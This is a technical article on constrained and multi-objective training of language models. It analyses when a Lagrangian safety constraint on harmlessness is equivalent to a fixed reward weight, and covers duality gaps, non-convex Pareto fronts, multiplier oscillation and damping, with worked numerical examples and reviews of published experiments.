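COVER scores highest on constraint following, but its margin over equal weights is 0.021, which is smaller than the equal-weight runs' standard deviation of 0.039. No fixed vector in the grid puts more than 0.35 on constraint following, so the grid doesn't test the obvious way to raise that score, which is to give it a larger weight.

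The second row uses COVER's average weights, held fixed. COVER scores 0.038 higher than these fixed weights on constraint following, and Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. They may be right, but the fixed weights score 0.035 higher on helpfulness, so neither method dominates the other.

The table also suggests that the equal-weight run did not reach the maximum of its own objective. Its three scores add up to 2.31, while those of the run with weights 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 add up to 2.56. However, the conciseness score depends on the run, because a response earns it by being shorter than the average of that run's earlier responses. The same response can therefore pass in one run and fail in another, whereas the theorems about weighted sums assume that each response has one score.

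The gradients provide further evidence of incomplete training. At a Pareto stationary policy, some weighted average of the scores' gradients is zero. Unless one of the gradients is zero, at least two of them must point in partly opposite directions. On the three models where Lu and Jiang measured gradients, the alignment between them was mostly non-negative. Noise in the measurements limits what one can infer, but these gradients appear to leave room to improve every score at once.

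COVER's best MATH-500 result also has a simpler explanation than a dent in the front, which is that COVER put more weight on accuracy. At its highest target, it raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base from 0.358 to 0.435, and responses grew from 116 to 189 tokens. The weight on accuracy had reached 74 per cent of the total, but the comparison includes no run with the weight fixed at that level. Mixing the equal-weight model with one trained on accuracy alone would match the 0.435, but with responses of about 285 tokens. COVER's result therefore lies beyond the line between those two models, as it would on a front that bulges outwards.

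Differences between seeds can be much larger than these gains. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, equal weights gave a mean final accuracy of 0.299 with a standard deviation of 0.212. MGDA also ran without a KL penalty, while most methods used a coefficient of 0.001. The study's safety experiment provides little evidence about harmlessness, because the toxicity classifier already gave the untrained model 0.999 out of 1.

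### The earlier dispute over multi-task learning

Researchers who train one network on several prediction tasks had a similar debate a few years earlier. Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that well-tuned weighted sums matched the specialised optimisers designed to improve on them.

Hu and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* with a proof that weighted sums can miss part of the front. They studied linear networks in which a shared layer reduces each input to q numbers, from which the network makes a prediction for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, each task can have its own number, so improving one task doesn't require making another worse. If q is smaller than k, the tasks must share numbers, and the network is called *under-parameterised*.

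With a single shared number, weighted sums reach the whole front only if one can reverse the signs of some tasks' targets so that no two of the tasks' best linear predictions are negatively correlated.

Three tasks whose best predictions have pairwise correlations of −0.2 fail the condition, because reversing the signs of any of the predictions still leaves at least one negative pair. Each task's score is the share of its predictable variation that the network captures. The network can score (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), with any of the three tasks in the lead, or (0.36, 0.36, 0.36). The balanced network is Pareto-optimal, but a random choice among the three lopsided ones averages (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The balanced network therefore lies in a dent in the front, 0.04 below that average on every task, and no weights select it.

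With two tasks, reversing the sign of one always removes a negative correlation, so the front is convex if the model has one shared number, and the trade-off disappears if it has two. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues to motivate GAPO, but they train on two scores, for which this linear model's front is always convex. The proof also does not cover large non-linear networks.

None of these experiments shows a dent in a trained language model's front, so there is no depth to report. Where the data allow a check, as with GAPO, the front bulges outwards. The summarisation experiment by Jiang and colleagues also fits this, since six evenly spaced weights gave policies spread along the front rather than clustered at its two ends. Shallow dents remain possible. Two equivalent ways of training Qwen3-8B differed by almost 0.02 in accuracy on MATH-500, so a comparison of single runs could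 not detect a dent smaller than that.

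## Why a solved constraint corresponds to one fixed weight

Suppose a developer requires expected harmlessness of at least 6 and uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the requirement. If training converges, it produces a policy and a final multiplier, λ\*. The developer could then retrain from the reference model with the weight fixed at λ\*. If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses and the objective includes a KL penalty, both runs have the same optimum.

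This result rests on three claims, each with its own condition:

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| A policy that maximises a weighted sum also solves the constrained problem whose threshold is the harmlessness it attains | None, apart from λ ≥ 0 |
| The solution for a given threshold maximises the weighted sum at some λ\* | No duality gap, and a finite λ\* |
| Training at a fixed λ\* leads to that same solution | Only one policy maximises the weighted sum at λ\* |

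The penalised helpfulness of a policy π is F(π) = E[r] − βKL, and its expected harmlessness is G(π). The constrained problem is to maximise F(π) subject to G(π) ≥ b, and the weighted sum is F(π) + λG(π).

### From a weight to a threshold

Let π maximise F + λG for some λ ≥ 0, and take any other policy π′ that is at least as harmless. Since π is the maximiser,

F(π′) + λG(π′) ≤ F(π) + λG(π),

and therefore F(π′) ≤ F(π) − λ[G(π′) − G(π)] ≤ F(π). No policy that is at least as harmless as π has higher penalised helpfulness, so π solves the constrained problem with threshold b = G(π).

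Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved this for any real-valued functions on any set. The functions need not be smooth or concave, and the set may be a list of separate options. In the example with a full answer A, a partial answer B and a refusal C, the policy at λ = 1 and β = 5 has an expected harmlessness of 4.75. It therefore has the highest penalised helpfulness of all policies with an expected harmlessness of at least 4.75.

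The developer learns which threshold a weight corresponds to only after finding the maximiser, and some thresholds may have no corresponding weight. If the model must always give the same response and there is no KL penalty, B is the solution for a threshold of 4, but the maximiser is A or C for every weight. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, though it may not solve every problem.

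The theorem also requires a true maximiser, which a training run may not produce. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on expected cost. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. The model trained at λ = 0.4 scored 4.26 on helpfulness and 0.58 on harmlessness, and the one trained at λ = 1 scored 2.90 and 9.47. Liu and colleagues call the λ = 0.4 model optimal for their limit, and it is the most helpful of the models they compared that meet the limit.

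But at λ = 0.4 the first model has a weighted sum of 4.49, while the second has 6.69. The first could still be the maximiser if its KL penalty were at least 2.2 points smaller than the second's. Otherwise, training at λ = 0.4 stopped short of the maximum, and a more helpful policy may meet the same limit.

### From a threshold to a weight

The converse starts from π\*, the solution for a given threshold b. For each λ, the *dual function* is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach:

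D(λ) = max over π of F(π) + λ[G(π) − b].

Since π\* meets the threshold, the Lagrangian at π\* is at least F(π\*) for every λ ≥ 0, so D(λ) is never below F(π\*). The *duality gap* is the lowest value of D minus F(π\*).

Suppose the gap is zero and D reaches its lowest value at a finite λ\*. Then

F(π\*) = D(λ\*) ≥ F(π\*) + λ\*[G(π\*) − b] ≥ F(π\*).

The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. The first inequality is therefore an equality, so π\* maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*. The Lagrangian differs from the weighted sum only by the constant λ\*b, so π\* also maximises the weighted sum. The second inequality is also an equality, so λ\*[G(π\*) − b] is zero, which means that either the policy meets the threshold exactly or λ\* is zero.

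Everett's method required the policy to use up every allowance exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, extended it to policies that leave part of an allowance unused, provided the λ for that allowance is zero. They also noted that these conditions describe a *saddle point* of the Lagrangian, where no change of policy can raise it and no change of λ can lower it. A Lagrangian training run that converges to its optimum stops at such a point.

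The usual guarantee of a zero gap has two parts. The first is that the penalised front does not curve inward. V(b), the highest penalised helpfulness available at threshold b, is therefore a concave curve, and each point on it has a supporting line that lies on or above the curve everywhere else. The line at b has slope −λ\*. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* uses this supporting line to prove that multipliers exist.

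The second part is *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to strictly exceed the threshold. Without it, the line could be vertical. In the example, no policy exceeds a threshold of 10. Only constant refusal meets it, and no finite weight produces constant refusal. Constant refusal has a penalised helpfulness of −5.49 at β = 5. D(λ) falls towards this value as λ grows, so the gap is still zero, but no finite λ reaches it.

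A strictly feasible policy also limits how large λ\* can be. If π̄ exceeds the threshold, then D(0) ≥ D(λ\*) ≥ F(π̄) + λ\*[G(π̄) − b], so

λ\* ≤ [D(0) − F(π̄)] / [G(π̄) − b].

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a bound of this kind. For a threshold of 6 in the example, constant refusal exceeds the threshold by 4, and D(0) is 6.32. The bound is (6.32 + 5.49)/4, or 2.95, so a developer would not need to search beyond 2.95.

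These guarantees apply when the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. For neural networks, *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), a paper on training language models to write database queries, bounds the gap in terms of how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy.

### Why the maximiser must be unique

The constrained solution maximises the weighted sum at λ\*, but other policies might do so too. For example, without a KL penalty, the best policy for a threshold of 6 gives A 40 per cent of the time and C otherwise. Its multiplier is 1, and at that weight A and C have equal weighted sums, so a run with the weight fixed at 1 could produce a policy that always gives A and misses the threshold.

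The KL penalty rules out such ties, so the single best policy at λ\* must be the constrained solution. A run with the weight fixed at λ\* will therefore find that solution if it reaches the maximum of its objective. It must use the same β, reference model, prompts and score models, because λ\* depends on all of them.

The multiplier need not be unique. If B scored (6, 6) and there were no KL penalty, every λ from 2/3 to 1.5 would be an optimal multiplier for a threshold of 6, and every λ strictly between those endpoints would select B.

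### The multiplier as a price

A weight is the rate at which penalised helpfulness trades against harmlessness along the penalised front, so λ\* is the penalised helpfulness lost per point of harmlessness when the threshold rises slightly. Borwein and Zhu credit Gale with the proof that, in well-behaved convex problems, the multipliers are exactly the slopes of the lines that touch V. Many lines touch V at a corner, which is why B at (6, 6) had a range of multipliers.

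For the example with a uniform reference model and β = 5, the solutions are:

| Threshold b | λ\* | Probability of A, B, C | E[g] | Penalised helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 | 1.78 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 4 | 5.34 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.26, 0.23, 0.51 | 6 | 3.21 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 0.11, 0.16, 0.74 | 8 | −0.04 |

The row for b = 6 is calculated from the unnormalised probabilities, which are e² for A, e^(0.8+0.8λ) for B and e^(2λ) for C. Expected harmlessness equals 6 when 2e^(2λ) = 3e² + e^(0.8+0.8λ), which gives λ\* ≈ 1.33. Training with a fixed weight of 1.33 would give the same three probabilities.

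At b = 6, raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers penalised helpfulness by about 0.13 points. Raising it by a full point lowers penalised helpfulness by 1.47 points, because λ\* rises from 1.33 to 1.62 over that range. Only part of this loss is raw helpfulness. At b = 6, a small increase in harmlessness lowers E[r] by about 0.95 times as much, and the rest of the 1.33 comes from a larger KL penalty. A developer who plots raw scores and reads λ\* as the slope of that curve would therefore overestimate the loss of raw helpfulness at b = 6.

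In the first row, the constraint is *slack*. Training on helpfulness alone already gives a harmlessness of 1.78, so a threshold of 1 changes nothing and its multiplier is zero. The same is true of every threshold up to 1.78. If the multiplier settles at zero, the developer could have left the constraint out, and the threshold has not made the model safer.

### Computing the multiplier before training

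A fixed weight can replace an adaptive one only if the developer knows λ\*. The standard procedure, as Li and colleagues describe it, finds λ\* during training by alternating between partially optimising the policy and taking small steps in λ. This takes a lot of computation, and the alternation may oscillate instead of settling.

Huang and colleagues avoid it by finding λ\* first. Substituting the formula for the best policy at each weight into the Lagrangian gives

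D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_ref[ exp((r + λg)/β) ] ] − λb,

where the outer average is over prompts and the inner one is over the reference model's responses. The formula contains no trained policy. A developer can therefore estimate D for every λ from one batch of responses by the reference model, each with its two scores.

The dual function is also easy to minimise. For any one policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and D follows the highest of these lines at each λ, so it is convex. Its slope is

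D′(λ) = E[g] − b,

with E[g] taken under the best policy for that λ. A negative slope means that this policy would miss the threshold, and a positive slope means that it would exceed it. In the example with b = 6, the slope is −1.25 at λ = 1 and 2.08 at λ = 2, so the minimum lies between them.

To estimate the slope from the batch, the developer weights each response by exp((r + λg)/β), rescales each prompt's weights to add up to one, and takes the weighted average of g. This lets the developer predict how harmless a policy would be before training it.

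Huang and colleagues state the constraint as a margin over the reference model, E[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b. Unlike a threshold on E[g] alone, this margin is unaffected by adding a constant to the scores, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

Their method has two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference model, score them, and minimise D by gradient descent, keeping λ at or above zero.
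2. Train the language model once on the score r + λ\*g. Their main version draws pairs of responses, labels one as preferred with the Bradley–Terry probability under this combined score, and then applies DPO.

A second version, for developers without reward models, first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. It then uses the change in each model's response probabilities as a score. It did slightly worse, which the paper attributes to errors in those two models.

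Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on a single A6000 graphics card. Huang and colleagues cite 20 hours per run on a faster card for an earlier method that adapts the multiplier.

### How well the predictions matched

To test the method, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a version of Alpaca-7B, and scored them with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They chose eight margins, computed λ\* for each and trained a model at each of the eight weights. They then measured how much safer each model was than the reference model on test prompts:

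| λ\* | Predicted gain in harmlessness | 95% interval for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the intervals, though the last is at the edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was safer than predicted. Over a range of almost seven points, the predictions differ from the middle of the intervals by at most about 0.4, which is accurate enough to choose a weight without a search. The models were safer than predicted at the lowest weights and probably a little less safe at the three highest, so a developer with a strict margin should aim slightly above it.

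The first row shows that helpfulness training can reduce safety. Training on helpfulness alone would have lowered harmlessness by more than 1.42, so the method needed a positive weight on harmlessness to limit the drop to that amount.

The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate of λ\*, but for strict margins the estimate was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. This is because the weights are exponential in the combined score. At the experiments' β = 0.1, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and one scores a point lower, it gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. The estimate therefore depends on the best few responses to each prompt, and a small sample is likely to miss the rare ones that are both safe and helpful. Without them, the method needs a higher λ to reach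 the same predicted margin.

The same safety model set the weight, labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so the test measures how well training followed that model's scores and would not detect errors in them. Huang and colleagues prove that small scoring errors cause only a small shortfall in true harmlessness, but their bound loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model.

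The experiment also does not compare a fixed-weight run with a Lagrangian run for the same threshold. The baselines include the model that Dai and colleagues trained with an adaptive multiplier, but that model was trained with a different algorithm and much more data. The results therefore support the calculation of λ\*, but only the proof supports the equivalence of the two kinds of training.

### Choosing the weight at decoding time

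The same calculation works without any training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which uses λ\* to choose among the responses of an unchanged language model. LARA estimates the dual function D from a small set of calibration prompts. The slope of D never falls as λ rises, so LARA can find λ\* by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the point where the slope is zero. If the slope is already zero or positive at λ = 0, the constraint is slack and λ\* is zero.

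The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest r + λ\*g. On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated weight was 0.6. Smaller weights broke the safety limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The same pattern appeared with Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Best-of-N produces a different policy from the KL-penalised one that the calibration assumes, although the paper treats best-of-N as an exact use of the theory. In the example, λ\* = 1.33 ranks C first, A second and B third. Choosing the best of two samples from the uniform reference model gives the required expected harmlessness of 6, but choosing the best of four at the same weight gives 8.07. A developer therefore has to check that the policy meets the threshold at the N the system will use.

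LARA can also guide the choice of each token as the model writes. The paper calls this version a heuristic, because the exact probability of the next token depends on all the ways the response could continue.

The paper also proves that the error in the estimated λ\* shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants are very large. For scores between −10 and 10, β = 5 and a search up to λ = 2, the relevant error term falls below 1 only with more than 10²² responses per prompt. The experiments are much better evidence that small calibration sets are enough.

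The evaluation compared λ = 0, 0.6 and 2 on Llama. The weight made a large difference to harmfulness as graded by separate reward and cost models, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so the paper concludes that its ratings merged the two qualities into one. That is plausible, but the weight may also have produced improvements that only cost models of this kind can detect.

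### One average constraint, one weight

A threshold on average harmlessness has a single multiplier that applies to every prompt, so it is equivalent to one fixed weight. The threshold also lets safe prompts make up for dangerous ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is unsafe.

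The three-response example shows what this does to the weight. Add a second, equally common prompt that is harmless, with two possible responses: an answer scoring (10, 9) and a refusal scoring (0, 10). The reference model gives each half the time, β is 5 and the threshold is 6. The solution depends on whether the threshold applies to the average or to each prompt:

| | λ\* for the dangerous prompt | Its harmlessness | λ\* for the harmless prompt | Its harmlessness |
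|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the average | 0.45 | 2.87 | 0.45 | 9.13 |
| Threshold on each prompt | 1.33 | 6 | 0 | 9.12 |

With a threshold on the average, the model gives the full answer to the dangerous prompt 57 per cent of the time, and a single fixed weight of 0.45 gives the same result. With a threshold on each prompt, each prompt becomes a separate problem with its own multiplier, so no single weight gives the same result. A weight of 1.33 for both prompts would meet both thresholds, but the model would refuse the harmless request 15 per cent of the time instead of 12.

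Peng and colleagues found the same problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, which is expected when the constraint is slack and its multiplier is zero.

They replaced each cost c with max(c, 0) so that very safe responses could not offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses then fell. Their objective still has a single multiplier, but the new constraint requires the average of max(c, 0) to be at most zero. No policy can make that average negative, so Slater's condition fails. With a KL penalty, any finite weight leaves some probability on every unsafe response that the reference model might give. No fixed weight therefore solves this stricter problem exactly, though a large one may come close.

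*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. In its safety experiment, the model's probability of refusing must be at least one set value for each unsafe prompt and at most another for each safe prompt, while the model stays close to a helpful but unsafe one. Some of these constraints may be impossible to meet, for instance if a label is wrong. The method therefore allows individual constraints to be relaxed for a penalty, which keeps any one multiplier from growing too large. Across three tasks with small models, it reduced the worst violations and mostly preserved performance. To get the same result with fixed weights, a developer would need to know the right weight for every training example.

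*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) goes further and sets a constraint at every step of a response, which requires a new multiplier for each token. Since an exact calculation would be too slow, the paper approximates the dual function by a parabola around λ = 0 and uses the parabola's lowest point as the multiplier. This estimate can be very inaccurate when λ\* is far from zero. In the three-response example with a threshold of 6, the parabola gives a multiplier of 2.2 instead of 1.33, and the resulting policy has a harmlessness of 8.5.

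## Where the correspondence between multiplier and weight fails

Retraining with the weight fixed at a Lagrangian run's final multiplier, λ\*, gives the same policy if there is no duality gap and only one policy maximises the weighted sum at λ\*. Without a KL penalty, several policies may tie for the maximum at λ\*. A duality gap can arise if the policy must be deterministic, or if the network can represent only some policies. With a suitable change to the multiplier's updates, a Lagrangian run can settle on a policy that doesn't maximise the weighted sum at any weight.

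### A multiplier that cycles between two policies

In the example, a full answer A is at (10, 0), a partial answer B is at (4, 4) and a refusal C is at (0, 10). With no KL penalty and a threshold of 6 on expected harmlessness, the solution is to choose A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. At λ\* = 1, this mixture has the same weighted score as A or C alone.

Suppose training finds the best policy for the current λ, and then raises λ by 0.03 for each point by which harmlessness falls short of 6, or lowers it by 0.03 for each point of excess. Below λ = 1 the best policy is A, which falls 6 points short, so λ rises by 0.18. Above λ = 1 the best policy is C, which exceeds the threshold by 4 points, so λ falls by 0.12. Starting from zero, λ climbs to 1.08 in six steps and then repeats this cycle:

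| λ | Best policy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | C | −0.12 |
| 0.96 | A | +0.18 |
| 1.14 | C | −0.12 |
| 1.02 | C | −0.12 |
| 0.90 | A | +0.18 |

Two steps in every five give A and three give C, so the average over the cycle is exactly the 40–60 mixture. In the long run, the rises in λ must balance the falls, which takes three Cs for every two As. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 1, but the policy would still jump between the two extremes.

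This is *average* convergence, in which the average of all the policies visited approaches the solution. A developer who deploys the final model needs *last-iterate* convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the solution. Without it, the developer here would get a model that either always answers or always refuses.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in another. At λ\*, where both multipliers are 1, the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy maximises the weighted sum. The duality gap is zero, but λ\* gives no information about how the robot should move.

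They argue that such ties are common. For any fixed weights, at least one deterministic policy is among the maximisers, so if the best way to meet a constraint is to randomise, the randomised policy must tie with a deterministic one at λ\*.

Their remedy is to train one policy that takes λ as an input, and to keep updating λ while the policy is in use. They prove that, averaged over the long run, this policy meets the constraints and comes close to the best possible reward. A chatbot that worked this way would give full answers until its recent responses had fallen far enough short of the threshold, and would then start refusing, so whether someone got an answer would depend on what it had just told other people.

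A developer could also save the policies from the cycle and choose one at random for each request. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing a long sequence of networks is impractical, and that averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour. But two networks are enough in the three-response example. The developer could train one at a weight just below 1 and the other at a weight just above 1, then send 40 per cent of requests to the first. The constrained solution corresponds to two fixed weights and a probability rather than one weight.

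Cycles can be wider when the policy learns gradually, because it lags behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the robot this way, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Oscillation with a KL penalty

A KL penalty removes the ties, so the best policy changes smoothly with λ. Training may still oscillate. Suppose that near the solution, expected harmlessness is too high by d and the multiplier is too high by e. Let α be the step size for the policy, measured by its effect on response probabilities (a *natural gradient* step), and η the step size for the multiplier. If training updates both at the same time, then to a good approximation

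new d = (1 − αβ)d + αVar(g)e,

new e = e − ηd.

The KL penalty shrinks d, while an excessive multiplier pushes harmlessness up. The multiplier in turn falls when harmlessness is too high. When the two errors oscillate, each step changes their size by an average factor of √(1 − αβ + αηVar(g)). They die out only if

η < β/Var(g).

In the three-response example with a threshold of 6, the upper limit on the step size η is about 0.27 at β = 5 and 0.004 at β = 0.1. With no KL penalty, no step size is small enough.

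To illustrate the case without a penalty, Li and colleagues use a simple game in which x rises in proportion to y, and y falls in proportion to x. The solution is (0, 0), but each step is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the solution, so it ends slightly further away. When x and y are single numbers and the step size is 0.1, the distance to the solution doubles about every 140 steps.

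They propose an *optimistic* method, which acts on a prediction of the next gradient. Each round first computes a provisional policy and multiplier, then uses them to make the actual updates. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the latest policy and multiplier converge to the solution, and a bound on their combined error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that some policy strictly exceeds every threshold, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum positive probability. When the policy is a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the policy updates.

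Their small test has two responses. One is worth 1 point of reward, but the policy may give it at most 30 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, the standard method never settled, while the optimistic one converged. The variance of the safety score at the solution is 0.21, so by the formula above, the standard method would be stable near the solution without optimism if the multiplier step were below about 0.24. Updating the policy and the multiplier in turn would also make it stable there, even with a step size of 0.6.

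The language-model test has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Dai and colleagues. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard method unstable. With those step sizes, the optimistic method scored better on helpfulness and safety, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat a standard run with well-chosen step sizes.

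With a KL penalty and an unrestricted policy, oscillation therefore means that training has failed to reach the solution, and is not evidence that fixed weights cannot select it.

### What a duality gap measures

Now require the model to give one fixed response with a harmlessness of at least 4. The only choices that qualify are B and C, and B is more helpful, so the constrained optimum is 4. The dual function is the highest of three lines, one for each response:

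D(λ) = max(10 − 4λ, 4, 6λ).

It is lowest at λ = 1, where its value is 6, so the gap is 2. At λ = 1, A and C each have a Lagrangian value of 6, while B has 4, so training with the weight fixed at 1 would not select B.

The developer would gain the missing 2 points by randomising. A policy that gives A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise meets the threshold with a helpfulness of 6. Allowing such mixtures raises the constrained optimum here but leaves the dual function unchanged, because the dual function takes a maximum over policies at each λ and adding mixtures never changes that maximum.

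The gap depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Best single response | Its helpfulness | Lowest value of D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap disappears at thresholds of 0 and 10, where the solutions are A and C, the two responses that a weighted sum can select. The gap is larger at a threshold of 1 than at 4 because at 1, B exceeds the requirement by 3 points, and no single response uses that slack.

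A Lagrangian run restricted to single responses would not settle on B at a threshold of 4 either. If each step used the best response for the current λ, the run would cycle between A and C, with 60 per cent of its steps on A. Its average over those steps would match the best randomised policy, which the developer had ruled out.

With many different prompts, the gap shrinks along with the dents in the front.

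### Gaps in networks

A stochastic policy can also have a gap if it has too few parameters. The earlier model with a single caution parameter θ mostly gives B at θ = 0 and scores (4.2, 4.2). For a threshold of 4.2, this is the best policy the model can represent. The dual value is 5.8, because large negative and positive values of θ bring the policy arbitrarily close to A and C. The gap is therefore 1.6.

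Two years before their paper on ties, the same four researchers had studied how much a richer policy class would help. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that there is no gap over all stochastic policies, given bounded rewards and a policy that strictly exceeds the thresholds. They then assume that a network can imitate any policy closely, so that in each situation its probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ε in total. For a model that gives one response per prompt, the network's dual value is below the true optimum by at most

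(R + λG)ε,

where R and G are the largest sizes of the two scores, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold.

The three-response example shows where this bound comes from. Let ε be 0.01, with no KL penalty and a threshold of 6. Imitating a policy then changes each expected score by at most 0.1. The best policy for a threshold of 6.1 has a helpfulness of 3.9, so the network's imitation of it has a harmlessness of at least 6 and a helpfulness of at least 3.8. This imitation meets the threshold of 6, so the network's constrained optimum is at least 3.8. The network's dual value lies between that optimum and the true optimum of 4, so its duality gap is at most 0.2. The bound is larger when decisions affect later situations, because early errors carry forward.

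Paternain and colleagues tested the prediction in a grid world with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the policy had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When they solved for the best route exactly at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. They then required the policy to act the same way throughout each group of nearby squares. Larger groups widened the gap, and with very large groups the policy could not learn a successful route.

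A proof of zero duality gap may not apply to the network in use. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a *complete* parametrisation, which can represent every policy. The kinds they consider have a separate parameter for each action in each situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so a language model can't have a separate parameter for each and has to rely on approximating a complete parametrisation well.

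A small duality gap also means only that the optimal values of the primal and dual problems are close, which gives little information about which policy training will return. In the example with ties, the gap was zero, but training with a fixed weight of 1 could still produce a policy that always refuses. When the policy is a neural network, training may also miss the best policy for a given λ. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues that optimises the policy almost fully before each change in the multiplier. This reduces interference between the policy and multiplier updates, but it takes a lot of computation, and the optimisation at each λ is still non-convex.

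### How damping holds a policy in a dent

Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example has a non-convex Pareto front that is easy to analyse. A single parameter x sets both the helpfulness lost, cos x, and the harm, sin x. The harm must not exceed a limit ε. For ε = 0.6, the solution is x\* ≈ 0.644, and no fixed weight produces it.

Solving the dual problem does not give a fixed weight that works here. For a fixed λ, the lowest value of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.6) is at one end of the dial, and equals the smaller of 1 − 0.6λ and 0.4λ. The dual problem maximizes this lowest value, which gives λ = 1 and a value of 0.4. The constrained minimum is 0.8, so the duality gap is 0.4. The solution's own multiplier, at which the slope of the weighted sum is zero, is 0.75. When there is a gap, these two definitions of "the multiplier" can give different numbers, and here 0.75 also fails as a fixed weight.

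In a second blog post, *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021), Degrave and Korshunova tried solving the dual and then fixing λ on their two toy models. This worked on the convex front, but on the non-convex front the constraint had no effect in some runs.

Degrave and Korshunova then updated λ during training, with gradient descent on the parameters and gradient ascent on λ. This also worked on the convex front, but on the non-convex one training kept oscillating. λ grows while the policy violates the limit. When the policy meets the limit again, λ is still large, so it pushes the policy well inside the limit before λ falls back. They warn that stopping such a run at a convenient moment can make it look successful.

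The cure dates from 1987. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, treat the policy as a moving mass. For very small steps, combining the updates for x and λ gives

acceleration + L″ × velocity + (sin x − ε)cos x = 0,

where L″ is the second derivative of cos x + λ sin x. The last term acts like a spring that pulls the policy towards the limit, and L″ acts like friction. If L″ is positive, the oscillations die out. At the solution for ε = 0.6, L″ is −1.25, so the friction is negative and the oscillations grow.

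Platt and Barr add a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(sin x − ε)², which turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. The penalty and its slope are both zero when the harm is exactly at the limit, so the solution stays where it was. But the penalty adds c cos²x to the friction there, which becomes

−1.25 + 0.64c.

This is positive if c is above about 1.95. In general, c must exceed (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 4.6 for a limit of 0.8 and 12.1 for 0.9.

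In one of Platt and Barr's experiments, a network had to recover a grid of ones and zeros from a noisy signal. Without the penalty, the network oscillated. A penalty coefficient of 0.2 stopped the oscillation for both 5 by 5 and 20 by 20 grids, and values from 0.02 to 2 also worked. When Degrave and Korshunova added this kind of damping to their code, training converged on both the convex and the non-convex front.

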